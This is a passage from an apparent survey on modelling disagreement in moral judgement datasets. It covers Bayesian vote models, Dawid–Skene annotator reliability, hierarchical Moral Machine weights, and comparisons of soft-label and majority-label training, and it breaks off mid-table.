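Researchers controlled who was on the road in the Moral Machine, but they don't control the stories people post on Reddit, where features tend to occur together. If posts about weddings attract more "wrong" verdicts, that may be because they are often also about money or family quarrels, and the coefficient for "wedding" could reflect either of those topics.

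Even a stable and accurate coefficient wouldn't justify giving a feature that weight in a moral decision. Both the final model and the one from the automatic method give homeless people less weight than executives, and large people less weight than athletes. These weights help predict participants' choices, but very few people would take them as proof that an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's.

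The low weight for criminals could have several sources. Agrawal and colleagues think that participants partly denied criminals the moral status of human beings, and they also mention retribution and concern for the consequences. Two people could agree on the coefficient, but one might defend it because they think criminals deserve less protection, while the other would want to correct for it because they think it comes from dehumanisation.

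## How do Bayesian models estimate a moral label from few or unreliable judges?

Eight verdicts on a Reddit story, or three ratings of an everyday scene, give only a rough idea of what a larger group would think. Bayesian models can quantify this uncertainty. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data are considered, and use the data to update it to a new distribution called the posterior.

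### Three votes and a hundred

Let *p* be the share of a community that would call an act wrong. A uniform prior treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If *n* randomly chosen members vote and *k* of them say "wrong", the posterior is proportional to

*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

The posterior is a beta distribution with a mean of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the uniform prior works like two extra votes, one for each answer. Statisticians call this model the beta-binomial.

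| Votes for "wrong" | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that most of the community would say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 | 94% |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 98% |

Majority voting gives both acts the same label. The raw vote shares, 100% and 60%, make the first act look far more clearly condemned, but its three votes are compatible with anywhere from 40% of people to nearly everyone condemning it. We can be slightly surer that a majority condemns the second act, though that majority is probably smaller.

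With so few votes, the prior matters a lot. Suppose that about 30% of judges condemn a typical act in the dataset, and we give this the weight of ten votes, three for "wrong" and seven for "not wrong". The mean for the first act falls from 0.80 to 6/13, or 0.46, while the mean for the second falls only from 0.60 to 63/110, or 0.57.

The intervals allow for luck in who happened to vote, but not for an unrepresentative pool of voters.

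### Several possible answers

The Dirichlet-multinomial model does the same for more than two answers. Its prior gives each answer *j* a number αⱼ, which works like a count of imaginary votes. After *N* real votes, *Yⱼ* of them for answer *j*, the estimated share for that answer is

(*Yⱼ* + αⱼ) / (*N* + *A*), where *A* is the sum of all the αs.

In one of the Reddit stories in Scruples, the poster asks whether it is wrong not to tip when collecting a takeaway. Two commenters blamed the poster, three blamed the other person, and nobody chose the other three verdicts. If the prior adds one imaginary vote for each verdict, the estimated shares are 30% for blaming the poster, 40% for blaming the other person, and 10% for each unused verdict. This prior has as much influence as the five commenters because it also adds five votes. If it adds only 0.2 of a vote for each verdict, the estimates are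 37%, 53%, and 3% for each unused verdict.

A light prior also did best on a non-moral task in Kohli's (2026) *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. A hundred people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained models on the votes of a few of these people and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the models' predictions were from the votes of the full hundred. With ten judges per item, adding a third of an imaginary vote to each answer cut the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost matching the 0.136 from training on all hundred. With three judges, adding a whole imaginary vote to each answer raised the divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

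A good prior helps less in identifying which items divide people. Kohli measured the entropy of each item's votes, which is higher when the votes are more evenly spread. The entropy of three judges' votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all hundred judges' votes. The correlation was 0.74 for ten judges and 0.85 for twenty.

### Is the model unsure, or are people divided?

Bayesian models can also describe the uncertainty of a neural network that predicts people's votes. An ordinary network gives each answer a single probability. A probability of 0.5 for "wrong" could mean either that people are likely to split evenly or that they are likely to agree, but on an answer the network can't predict.

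Lourie and colleagues separated the two by changing the network's last layer. Their network produces a number *zⱼ* for each answer, as an ordinary one does, but uses αⱼ = e^(*zⱼ*) as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible vote shares. If *A* is the sum of these parameters, the mean share for each answer is αⱼ/*A*, the same probability that an ordinary network would give. A larger *A* concentrates the distribution more tightly around these means, which represents greater certainty about the shares.

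For two answers, αs of 50 and 50 give a 95% probability that the share of the public choosing the first answer is between 0.40 and 0.60, so the network predicts a divided public. With αs of 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is still 0.5, but there is a 41% chance that the share is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

To train the network, one adjusts the αs to make the actual votes probable. The standard formula for that probability is

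P(votes) = [*N*! / ∏ *Yⱼ*!] × [Γ(*A*) / Γ(*N* + *A*)] × ∏ [Γ(*Yⱼ* + αⱼ) / Γ(αⱼ)],

where ∏ means multiplying over all the answers. The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(*n*) = (*n* − 1)! for a positive whole number *n*. The formula printed by Lourie and colleagues has Γ(*N*) and Γ(*Yⱼ*) where the factorials should be. Since Γ(0) is undefined, their version breaks down whenever an answer gets no votes, as four of the five verdicts did in the story about the insurance salesperson. Putting the factorials back doesn't alter what the network should learn, because they don't depend on the αs.

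Suppose five people choose the less ethical of two actions. These are the probabilities of two possible results:

| αs for the two actions | All five choose the first action | Three choose the first, two the second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (expects division) | 3% | 31% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (unsure) | 25% | 12% |

A unanimous vote therefore favours the second row, and a close vote favours the first. An ordinary network that outputs 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.69 per vote in either case, so it can't learn to distinguish the two.

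The method needs several votes per item, since the probability of a single vote depends only on the mean. In the tests by Lourie and colleagues, the new layer predicted votes about as well as an ordinary one trained on soft labels. The layer's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. A network trained on one Reddit forum could make very confident but wrong predictions about the judgements of people in another country.

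### The highest score to hope for

Nobody can predict every vote when people disagree, so Lourie and colleagues also asked how well a perfect predictor would do. They imagined an oracle that knows exactly what share of the community would give each answer, but not who will vote. In the earlier example of a 70/30 split, the oracle's expected cross-entropy is 0.61.

The true shares are unknown, and the observed ones are a poor substitute. If 80% of people would call an act wrong, there is a 33% chance that five random judges will all call it wrong. In that case, an oracle that used the observed share of 100% would get a perfect score of 0 on the item, while an oracle that knew the true share would predict 0.8 and score 0.22.

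The estimator, called BEST, deals with this in four steps:

1. Fit one set of αs to the votes on all items, so that the prior comes from the data.
2. Add each item's votes to the αs, which gives a posterior for that item's true shares.
3. Draw a set of shares from each posterior and score them as predictions of the actual votes.
4. Repeat the third step thousands of times and average the scores.

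Here are the cross-entropies on the test data, where lower is better:

| | Equal probability for every answer | Best network tested | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (five verdicts) | 1.609 | 1.030 | 0.742 |
| Pairs of actions | 0.693 | 0.566 | 0.498 |

On the pairs, the network's score of 0.566 covers about two-thirds of the distance from guessing to the oracle score that BEST estimates. Without BEST, a reader might compare 0.566 with a perfect score of 0 and conclude that the network had learned little. The network also covers about two-thirds of the distance on the stories, but guessing is too easy a standard there. Always predicting the overall frequencies of the five verdicts, without reading the stories, would score about 1.13 per vote, not far behind the network.

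In simulations that resembled the Reddit data, BEST came within 0.1% of the oracle's true cross-entropy, but the error rose to 1.1% with only three annotators per item. The simulations also guaranteed that voters were independent and that the number of votes was unrelated to the answers, neither of which is guaranteed on a forum. If commenters copy one another, a story looks less divisive than it is, and BEST sets the performance target too high. A predictor can also beat the oracle on a particular test set by luck, so BEST's estimate is a limit on expected performance rather than on any single result.

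### Working out who is reliable

The discussion so far has treated all judges as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their setting was medicine, where observers often disagree about a patient, and researchers now widely use their model to combine annotators' labels.

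The Dawid–Skene model gives each item a hidden true label and each annotator a table of error rates. Suppose three annotators have judged many acts, and we already know their tables:

| Annotator | Says "wrong" when the act is wrong | Says "wrong" when it is not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 40% |
| Carl | 60% | 40% |

Ana calls a new act wrong, and Ben and Carl call it not wrong. Starting from even odds, Ana's answer multiplies the odds on "wrong" by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Ben's and Carl's answers each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The result is odds of 4 to 1, so the model gives "wrong" a probability of 80% and overrules the majority. In general, the probability that the true label is *k* is proportional to

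π*ₖ* × (the probability, for each annotator, of the answer they gave if the true label is *k*, all multiplied together),

where π*ₖ* is how common label *k* is in the dataset.

In practice, nobody knows the tables, and estimating them seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene get round this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a rough probability for each act, such as its vote share.
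2. Use these probabilities to estimate the tables. If the acts Ana judged have probabilities of being wrong that add up to 40, and the ones she called wrong contribute 34 of that, then her rate of recognising wrong acts is 34/40, or 85%. The average probability across all acts gives π.
3. Use the new tables to recalculate each act's probability, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

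This is the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Each round makes the observed answers at least as probable as before.

The model estimates each annotator's table from patterns of agreement, so it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If we swap "wrong" and "not wrong" in all the hidden labels and reverse every annotator's table, the observed answers are exactly as probable as before. Only the assumption that annotators are usually right rules out this reversed solution, and the same assumption decided the earlier calculation about eating meat. Dawid and Skene's method can show that Ana is more consistent with the truth than Ben only once something has fixed which answers count as the truth.

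### Language models as extra annotators

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a version of this model to compare language models with people. The labels record which moral values a text expresses, not whether an act is wrong. They come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, a tweet that says "Stand with our troops" expresses loyalty, whether or not the reader supports the troops.

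In the data, nearly 700 people made more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. Skorski and Landowska gave each annotator's table a weak prior, equivalent to two and a half imaginary answers, two of them correct. They then added one language model at a time as an extra annotator and calculated its accuracy from its estimated table.

On average, the language models missed 19.4% of the moral content and the human annotators missed 52.7%, but the models raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%). Skorski and Landowska conclude that the three main models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) typically rank among the top quarter of annotators. On the Reddit comments, however, two of the three did worse than most of the human coders at recognising fairness. Rankings on that corpus compare the models with only six coders.

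A language model's own answers help determine the hidden labels against which it is scored. This matters most for the news passages, which had only 1.3 human annotations each on average, compared with 3.8 for the tweets and 3.4 for the Reddit comments. The label for a typical news passage therefore rests on one or two crowdworkers and the model being tested. The language models also had their biggest lead over the average annotator on the news passages, where their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of moral and non-moral texts classified correctly) was 19 points higher, compared with 11 or 12 points elsewhere. Some of that lead may be because untrained crowdworkers labelled the news passages while trained coders labelled the other two corpora, but the scoring method probably favours the language models too.

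Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts in which a language model had found much more moral content than people had. The expert agreed with the model in most cases. That supports the claim that people miss moral content, but reviewing only these posts can't show what the language models missed.

*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), by the same two researchers, had reached the opposite conclusion, that language models overlook moral content. That study counted a text as expressing a value if even one annotator said so. Suppose annotators recognise half of the tweets that express loyalty, wrongly mark 10% of the others, and 15% of all tweets express it. If one annotator in four marks a tweet, the Dawid–Skene model gives a 13% probability that it expresses loyalty. If two in four do, the probability is 58%. The one-annotator rule counts both tweets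 as loyalty, so a language model that marks neither has two misses. Under a strict majority rule, it would have none. Whether a language model seems too sensitive or not sensitive enough therefore depends partly on how researchers combine the human labels.

### Different weights for different people

People can also disagree because they care about different things. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) modelled this using the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should save. Kim and colleagues estimated separate weights for each person, whereas the regression by Agrawal and colleagues gave all participants the same weights.

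The model first replaces the characters and road conditions with 18 broader features, such as being young, female or a doctor. As in the earlier pairwise models, the chance of choosing an outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' scores, but here each score uses the judge's own feature weights.

A typical participant judged only 13 dilemmas, far too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. A hierarchical model helps by treating people as members of a group, such as a country, and letting each person's weights vary around the group's average. This extends the idea of varying intercepts for harsh and lenient judges to every weight.

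Suppose the group's average weight for saving children is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One participant's own answers suggest a weight of 3.0, with a standard error of 1.0. The posterior estimate gives those answers a share of 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.0²), or 0.2, so it lies a fifth of the way from 1.0 to 3.0, at 1.4. If the participant had answered enough dilemmas to reduce the standard error to 0.25, the share would be 0.8 and the estimate 2.6. The model also learns which weights are correlated. If people in the group who strongly favour babies usually favour pregnant women too, a participant's choices about babies shift the estimate for pregnant women, even if no pregnant women appeared in that participant's dilemmas.

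Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model by fitting it to each participant's first eight decisions and predicting the other five. They used groups of 4 to 128 people and compared the model with simpler ones. One used the same weights for everybody, so it could not capture personal differences. Another estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone, so its accuracy didn't improve as the group grew. The hierarchical model predicted better than both, and its accuracy improved in larger groups.

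In a separate check based on response times, 1,727 US participants took longer over dilemmas where the model put their probability of swerving close to 50%. This suggests that the model's probabilities reflect a person's own indecision, which is different from disagreement between people. Two people who are certain of opposite answers have probabilities near 0 and 1, and only their average is near 0.5. The evidence from response times isn't conclusive, though, because dilemmas with many characters probably take longer to read, and responses to them may also be harder to predict.

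As with ratings, a bell curve fits badly when people fall into two camps, so the model would pull anyone with few answers towards a middle position that nobody holds. The term "group norm" can also sound more authoritative than the estimate is. In one illustration, Kim and colleagues inferred Danish norms from 99 people who had visited the website.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

Kim and colleagues' model allows two people to disagree without either being mistaken, unlike the Dawid–Skene model. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, explains that the Dawid–Skene model attributes disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguity in the item.

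For the two votes at the start of this section, suppose every judge is right 60% of the time and we begin with even odds.

| Votes for "wrong" | Estimated share who would say "wrong" | Probability that the hidden label is "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 77% |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 99.97% |

For the second act, the vote share settles near 0.60 as more judges vote, while the probability of the hidden label approaches 1. Someone who uses that probability as a soft label may wrongly take 99.97% to mean that almost everybody agrees.

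Kohli found this pattern in two sets of chatbot conversations that many people had rated as safe or unsafe. The Dawid–Skene model gave one label a probability above 99% for 92% of the conversations in one set and 98% in the other. For the second set, Kohli compared estimates from ten raters per conversation with the vote shares of the full panel of more than a hundred. The Dawid–Skene probabilities were much further from the full panel's vote shares (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.29) than the ten raters' simple vote shares were (0.32). The model did worse because it treated differences of opinion as rater errors. Its estimated error tables imply that raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance.

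Kohli points out that this comparison takes the full panel's vote shares as the standard, so it penalises the model for estimating hidden labels instead, as it is designed to do. The comparison shows that the model is a bad way to estimate how people vote, but not that the hidden labels are wrong or that there are none.

Some questions clearly have a right answer. When software extracts a verdict from a Reddit comment, either the commenter blamed the post's author or they didn't, and anyone who reads it differently has made a mistake. Judgements about the author's conduct are harder to classify. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a shift among AI researchers away from the traditional view of disagreement as noise to remove. One reason was Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as more people judge, and that noise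 alone can't explain it. Persistence alone wouldn't rule out mistakes, since judges who are each wrong 40% of the time would also leave a steady minority of about 40%.

Researchers can sometimes see what people disagree about. In *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, May, Flek and Welch (2024) removed a number from each of 898 statements and asked annotators which values would make the verdict true. For "You shouldn't spend _ dollars on jewelry", one annotator answered any amount and another answered $5,000 or more. If both had been asked about a $3,000 necklace, the first would have objected and the second wouldn't. A Dawid–Skene model would count one of them as mistaken, even though they would just be applying different limits.

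The same data contain disagreements that don't reflect moral differences. Where the number was a person's age, some annotators gave infinity as the upper limit and others gave 80 or 100, though they presumably meant the same thing. May and colleagues also rejected people who gave the same answer to nearly every question. Keeping every vote would preserve these differences along with the moral ones.

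### Keeping perspectives but not mistakes

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tried to separate real disagreement between groups from unreliable answers. Its model gives each item a true label for every group of annotators, such as men and women, instead of one for everybody. On any item, an annotator either gives the group's true label or "spams", choosing an answer out of personal habit regardless of the item.

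In simulations with a minority group of 20%, the model recovered most of the minority's labels. Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model lost more of those labels as the groups disagreed more. The model's reliability estimates also correlated more strongly with true reliability (0.81) than did those of MACE (0.58), the method that Lourie and colleagues used to vet their workers. This supports the worry that such vetting can exclude careful people with unusual views.

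The model needs many judges to estimate a small group's view. With five annotations per item, it was 92% accurate about a group that made up 30% of annotators, but for a group of 10%, even fifteen annotations per item weren't enough to match that. The simulated annotators behaved just as the model assumes, with no honest disagreement inside a group, which is less true of real people. In tests on real ratings, the model improved predictions of how polite people find a text but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Grouping people by age or gender would have helped little with the YouTube comments that Lo and colleagues studied, since moral values in that data had no clear link with either.

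*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, June 2026) models each annotator individually instead of in groups, using the same corpus of tweets as Skorski and Landowska. For each moral foundation, 23 annotators had said whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither. The model adds a layer to BERT, an older language model, that adjusts its prediction for each annotator. The simpler version of this layer adds three numbers per annotator, one for each answer, to make that answer more or less likely. The other version gives each annotator a separate set of weights on 256 features of the text, so two annotators can respond differently to the same words.

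They scored the predictions of individual labels by average F1, out of 100. BERT alone scored 62.6, the simpler version 66.8 and the more flexible one 72.8. The flexible version helped most with loyalty and with authority and purity, the two foundations that annotators agreed on least. It raised the score for purity from 56.3 to 72.9, but for care only from 67.4 to 75.1.

Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is something a model can learn, not noise. The results show that much of it is systematic, but that needn't mean it reflects a moral perspective. An annotator who always answered "neither" to finish early would be perfectly predictable. The simpler version did about as well when the researchers replaced its learned numbers with how often each annotator had used each label.

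Apparent differences between annotators may also reflect which tweets they labelled. The tweets covered seven topics, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so an annotator who seems inclined to see harm everywhere may have received more tweets about harmful events. Comparisons within a group that saw similar tweets are more convincing. Two annotators in one such group both leaned towards seeing harm, but on fairness one tended to answer "neither" and the other tended to see the virtue. General carelessness or strictness wouldn't easily produce that pattern.

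Many applications still need a single label. Ren and colleagues produced one for each tweet by predicting how all 23 annotators would label it and averaging the predictions. The flexible version, which predicted individuals best, matched the combined human labels substantially less well than plain BERT did. They attribute this to gaps in the data, which meant the model had to predict how people would react to topics they had never labelled.

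Averaging is also a choice to give every annotator equal weight. The Dawid–Skene model instead weights judges by their estimated accuracy, but weights can't be set this way if there is no single right answer. Bachmann and colleagues add that the people affected by an AI system are usually not its annotators, and may have their own views about which labels to use and which sources to trust. They argue that the public should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

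## Do models trained on graded labels do better than models trained on binary ones?

Researchers can test what graded labels add by training the same model twice, once on majority labels and once on the votes behind them. The version trained on votes usually predicts vote shares better, but it isn't reliably better at picking the majority's verdict. The gains range from slight to large, partly because researchers tune and score their models differently. Few of these experiments use moral judgements.

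### Four ways to use the same votes

Lourie and colleagues tested this on Scruples by training BERT and RoBERTa, two language models now several generations old, on four kinds of target each: majority labels, soft labels, raw counts, and counts combined with their Dirichlet layer. With raw counts, every vote is a separate training example, so a story with 40 votes appears 40 times. Since the texts and models stayed the same, differences in the results come from the target, apart from luck and tuning.

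They scored the models by cross-entropy against the votes and by F1 against the majority label. For a given verdict, precision is the fraction of the network's uses of that verdict that match the majority label. Recall is the fraction of stories with that majority label that the network finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Lourie and colleagues averaged F1 over the five possible verdicts, giving each the same weight however rare it is. A network that always blamed the other person in the story would get about 0.82 for that verdict and 0 for the other four, for an average of about 0.164.

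These are the results on the development data, with the cross-entropy first (lower is better) and the average F1 in brackets (higher is better):

| Training target | Stories, BERT | Stories, RoBERTa | Pairs, BERT | Pairs, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.081 (0.218) | 1.043 (0.278) | 0.604 (0.728) | 0.578 (0.757) |
| Soft label | 1.053 (0.212) | 1.027 (0.346) | 0.594 (0.725) | 0.570 (0.764) |
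| Raw counts | 1.074 (0.235) | 1.045 (0.239) | 0.598 (0.728) | 0.570 (0.763) |
| Dirichlet | 1.059 (0.232) | 1.027 (0.296) | 0.595 (0.729) | 0.570 (0.760) |

Models trained on soft labels had a lower cross-entropy than those trained on majority labels in every column, but only by 0.008 to 0.028. BEST, the estimate of a perfect predictor's cross-entropy, is 0.735 for these stories and 0.495 for these pairs, so soft labels closed 5% to 10% of the gap between majority-label training and BEST. The choice of model mattered more, as RoBERTa trained on majority labels beat BERT trained on soft labels on both tasks.

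Each training pair had five votes, so training on counts multiplies the soft-label loss by five and should produce the same results as training on soft labels. For BERT the two differ by 0.004, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The difference between majority and soft labels is at least twice that for both models, so it is probably real. The difference of 0.001 between soft labels and the Dirichlet version is too small to be meaningful.

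F1 doesn't always improve when cross-entropy does. On the stories, soft labels raised RoBERTa's F1 from 0.278 to 0.346 but slightly lowered BERT's. F1 depends only on which verdict gets the highest probability, so a network can predict the votes much better without raising its F1. But on a close vote, a tiny shift in the predicted probabilities can change the top verdict, and a few such changes on a rare verdict can noticeably move the average F1.

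RoBERTa with the Dirichlet layer followed the same pattern on the test data. On the stories, its cross-entropy fell from 1.046 to 1.030 compared with majority labels, and its F1 from 0.305 to 0.302. On the pairs, its cross-entropy fell from 0.577 to 0.566 and its F1 rose from 0.746 to 0.783.

Raw counts did worse than soft labels on the stories, and with RoBERTa they did slightly worse than majority labels. Lourie and colleagues suspect uneven weighting is the cause. Some stories have thousands more votes than others, and half have eight or fewer. For the same error in the predicted shares, a story with 2,000 votes affects the network's training 250 times as much as a story with eight. The network therefore learns mostly from a few very popular stories, which may not resemble the rest.

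The Dirichlet loss also gives more weight to stories with many votes, but this effect levels off. Suppose there are two verdicts, the network gives both an α of 1, and three-quarters of voters choose the first. Going from 8 votes to 2,000 increases the gradient for the first α by only about 15%. This may be why the Dirichlet version did nearly as well as soft labels on the stories, while raw counts did worse.

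### What calibration can repair

The gains on Scruples may look small partly because the researchers calibrated every model with temperature scaling before scoring it. This method divides all of a model's outputs by the same number before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a model trained on majority labels gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 for an act that 70% of people condemn. Dividing its outputs by about 5.4 lowers this to 0.70.

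Temperature scaling, however, applies the same temperature to every item. If the network gives 0.99 both to an act that everyone condemns and to an act that 70% condemn, no temperature can make both probabilities right. Temperature scaling therefore removes general overconfidence, which majority labels encourage, but adds no information about which acts divide people. It also never changes which verdict is most probable, so F1 stays the same.

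The gains are larger in Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, which trains without a calibration step. They trained a small network on fixed representations from a larger model and repeated each run ten times from different random starting points. None of their three datasets is about morality. They measured accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the votes (lower is better).

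| Dataset | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness of a text | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The divergence fell on all three datasets, and the ten repetitions make it very unlikely that this was luck. Accuracy improved on only one dataset. Singh and colleagues report an average fall in divergence of 32%, but the table shows falls of 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%.

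They also tuned the two versions separately, choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss for each. That loss measures closeness to the votes for the soft-label version and closeness to the majority label for the majority-label version. They then compared the two versions on closeness to the votes, which only the soft-label version had been tuned for. Lourie and colleagues instead tuned the settings of all their BERT and RoBERTa models for closeness to the votes.

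Someone who has only majority labels can't calibrate or tune a model against vote shares, so the design used by Singh and colleagues comes closer to measuring what that person would gain from having the votes. Someone who already has the votes could use them to calibrate a model trained on majority labels, and should expect a smaller benefit from also training on them.

### Softness without information

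Soft labels discourage a network from giving any answer a probability near 1, and they also contain information about which items people disagree on. Label smoothing has only the first effect. It lowers the target for every majority label from 1 to, for example, 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other answers, whether or not anyone chose them.

*Same Target, Different Basins* includes this control in a study where about fifty people had sorted each photograph into one of ten categories. The cross-entropy against their votes was 0.728 for majority labels, 0.626 for label smoothing and 0.510 for soft labels. Label smoothing therefore achieved nearly half of the soft labels' improvement over majority labels without using any information about disagreement.

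The other half seems to depend on that information. The study also measured how well the network's uncertainty about an image matched the spread of people's answers. The correlation was 0.29 for majority labels and 0.39 for soft labels, but only 0.21 for label smoothing. Label smoothing made the network less confident in general but no better at identifying contested images. Accuracy was about 86% for both majority labels and label smoothing, and one percentage point higher for soft labels.

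A comparison can also mislead if the soft labels come from newer or better votes than the binary ones, because some of the improvement may come from correcting mistakes in the old labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of correcting labels from the effect of softening them, using images that people had relabelled. It first replaces each original label with the new majority label, and then replaces that with the new soft label. On the more ambiguous of its two datasets, the second step alone added between 4.0 and 7.1 percentage points of accuracy. So soft labels can help a network pick the right category, at least when many images are hard to classify. The Scruples comparison doesn't have this problem, because its majority labels and soft labels come from the same votes.

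### When there are only a few votes

Moral datasets often have three to eight votes per item, so their soft labels are rough. *Same Target, Different Basins* tested how much this matters by drawing small samples of votes for each photograph. Training on soft labels from five votes per photograph gave a cross-entropy of 0.586. This was worse than the 0.510 from soft labels based on all the votes, but much better than the 0.728 from majority labels based on all the votes.

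The study also compared soft labels with single votes. One method draws a random vote for each image at the start of every pass through the data, and another uses each image's votes in turn. Both train the network on one vote at a time, but over many passes the votes appear in the same proportions as in the soft label. With five votes per image, these methods lowered the cross-entropy from 0.586 to 0.560 and 0.565, respectively. With ten votes, they lowered it from 0.579 to 0.549 and 0.537.

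This is surprising, since the random method has the same expected objective as training on soft labels. The difference must come from the path that training takes. Changing the answer from pass to pass adds noise, especially for images with the most divided votes. This noise may keep the network from fitting the exact vote shares in a small sample, though the evidence is fairly weak. The single-vote methods did better at every sample size, but with only five training runs per comparison, none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. With the full set of votes, single votes and soft labels did not clearly differ.

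A wider study of text datasets also favours these simple methods. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using two language models and six measures of success. Using soft labels and treating each annotation as a separate training example did best in most cases. More elaborate methods, such as weighting items by how reliable their annotators seemed, generally did worse.

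Treating each annotation as a separate example is the same method as training on raw counts, which did badly on the Reddit stories. The results probably differ because of the data. The method is equivalent to using soft labels when every item has the same number of votes, as the pairs in Scruples do. If a few items have thousands of votes, they can dominate training, but researchers can prevent this by using soft labels or giving each item the same total weight.

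Training on the votes may also improve fairness, which accuracy doesn't measure. In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), the same four researchers compared majority labels with methods that use annotators' disagreement. They found that those methods made models fairer under certain configurations, without any explicit attempt to remove bias.

### Learning an order instead of a verdict

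The first version of *MM-SCALE* (February 2026) compared graded and binary training on moral ratings of actions in a pictured scene. It trained each of four models on the same human ratings with three losses. The binary classification loss teaches a model to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, the binary preference loss teaches it to favour the better of two actions, and the listwise loss teaches it to rank all the actions for an image.

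The listwise loss treats a ranking as a series of choices. The model picks the most acceptable action from the whole list, then the most acceptable of those that remain, and so on. Number the *k* actions from most to least acceptable according to people, and let *sᵢ* be the model's score for action *i*. The probability that the model produces the human order is

P(human order) = ∏ e^(*sᵢ*) / (e^(*sᵢ*) + e^(*sᵢ*₊₁) + … + e^(*sₖ*)),

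and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. Suppose there are three actions and the model scores them 2, 1 and 0, in the same order as people do. The probability of picking the best action first is 0.67, and the probability of then picking the second best is 0.73. The probability of the whole order is 0.49, and the loss is 0.72. If the model swapped the scores of the last two actions, the loss would rise to 1.72. With only two actions, the formula reduces to the pairwise model for comparisons.

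Listwise training, the graded method, did best at ranking the actions and at separating acceptable from unacceptable ones. Binary preference training did best on the third measure, the unsafe rate, which reflects how often a model favours actions that people rated as unacceptable. Anyone mainly concerned with avoiding bad actions would therefore have had a reason to choose the binary preference loss.

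The two wins are hard to credit to graded labels, because the loss changed along with the labels. The binary classifier was trained on each action separately, while the graded model was trained with a listwise loss, which compares actions for the same image. Two other comparisons could show whether the finer labels helped. One would compare the binary classifier with a model trained to predict the 1-to-5 rating of each action separately. The other would compare the listwise model with a ranking model trained only on which actions are acceptable.

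The listwise loss also discards information, because it uses only the order of the ratings. A model trained with it learns the same thing from three actions rated 5, 4 and 1 as from three rated 5, 2 and 1. A binary label that counts anything below 2.5 as unacceptable distinguishes these cases, because the middle action is acceptable in the first and unacceptable in the second. However, it doesn't record the order of actions that get the same label.

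The cut-off of 2.5 is a choice, and moving it could change which method has the lowest unsafe rate. In the later, cleaned dataset, about 22% of the actions fall below 2.5, and about 42% fall below 3.5. One rater who moves by one point can also change a label. An action rated 2, 2 and 3 has a mean of 2.33 and falls below the 2.5 cut-off, while an action rated 2, 3 and 3 has a mean of 2.67 and doesn't.

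Some measures may also favour the loss that resembles them. A listwise loss directly rewards a correct order, so it ought to do well on a ranking score. The developers thought the unsafe rate similarly favoured binary objectives, but binary classification had the worst unsafe rate of the three, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Kurniawan and colleagues also tested some methods that trained a model directly on one of the measures used to judge it, such as soft accuracy, which adds up the overlap between the predicted and actual vote shares. Ordinary training on soft labels or separate votes still did better overall.

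The later version of *MM-SCALE* omits the training comparison. It tests existing models without training any, and lists training methods that improve the ordering of actions as future work. Its results also give reason for caution about ranking scores, because models with no special training score at least 0.93 out of 1 on a common ranking measure but often misorder actions for the same image. The evidence for listwise training on moral ratings therefore rests on one comparison from an earlier version of the paper.

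### Fine-tuning larger language models

Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, trained three larger language models on Scruples to match the spread of human judgements. These are the cross-entropies for the pairs of actions before and after this training:

| Model | Before | After |
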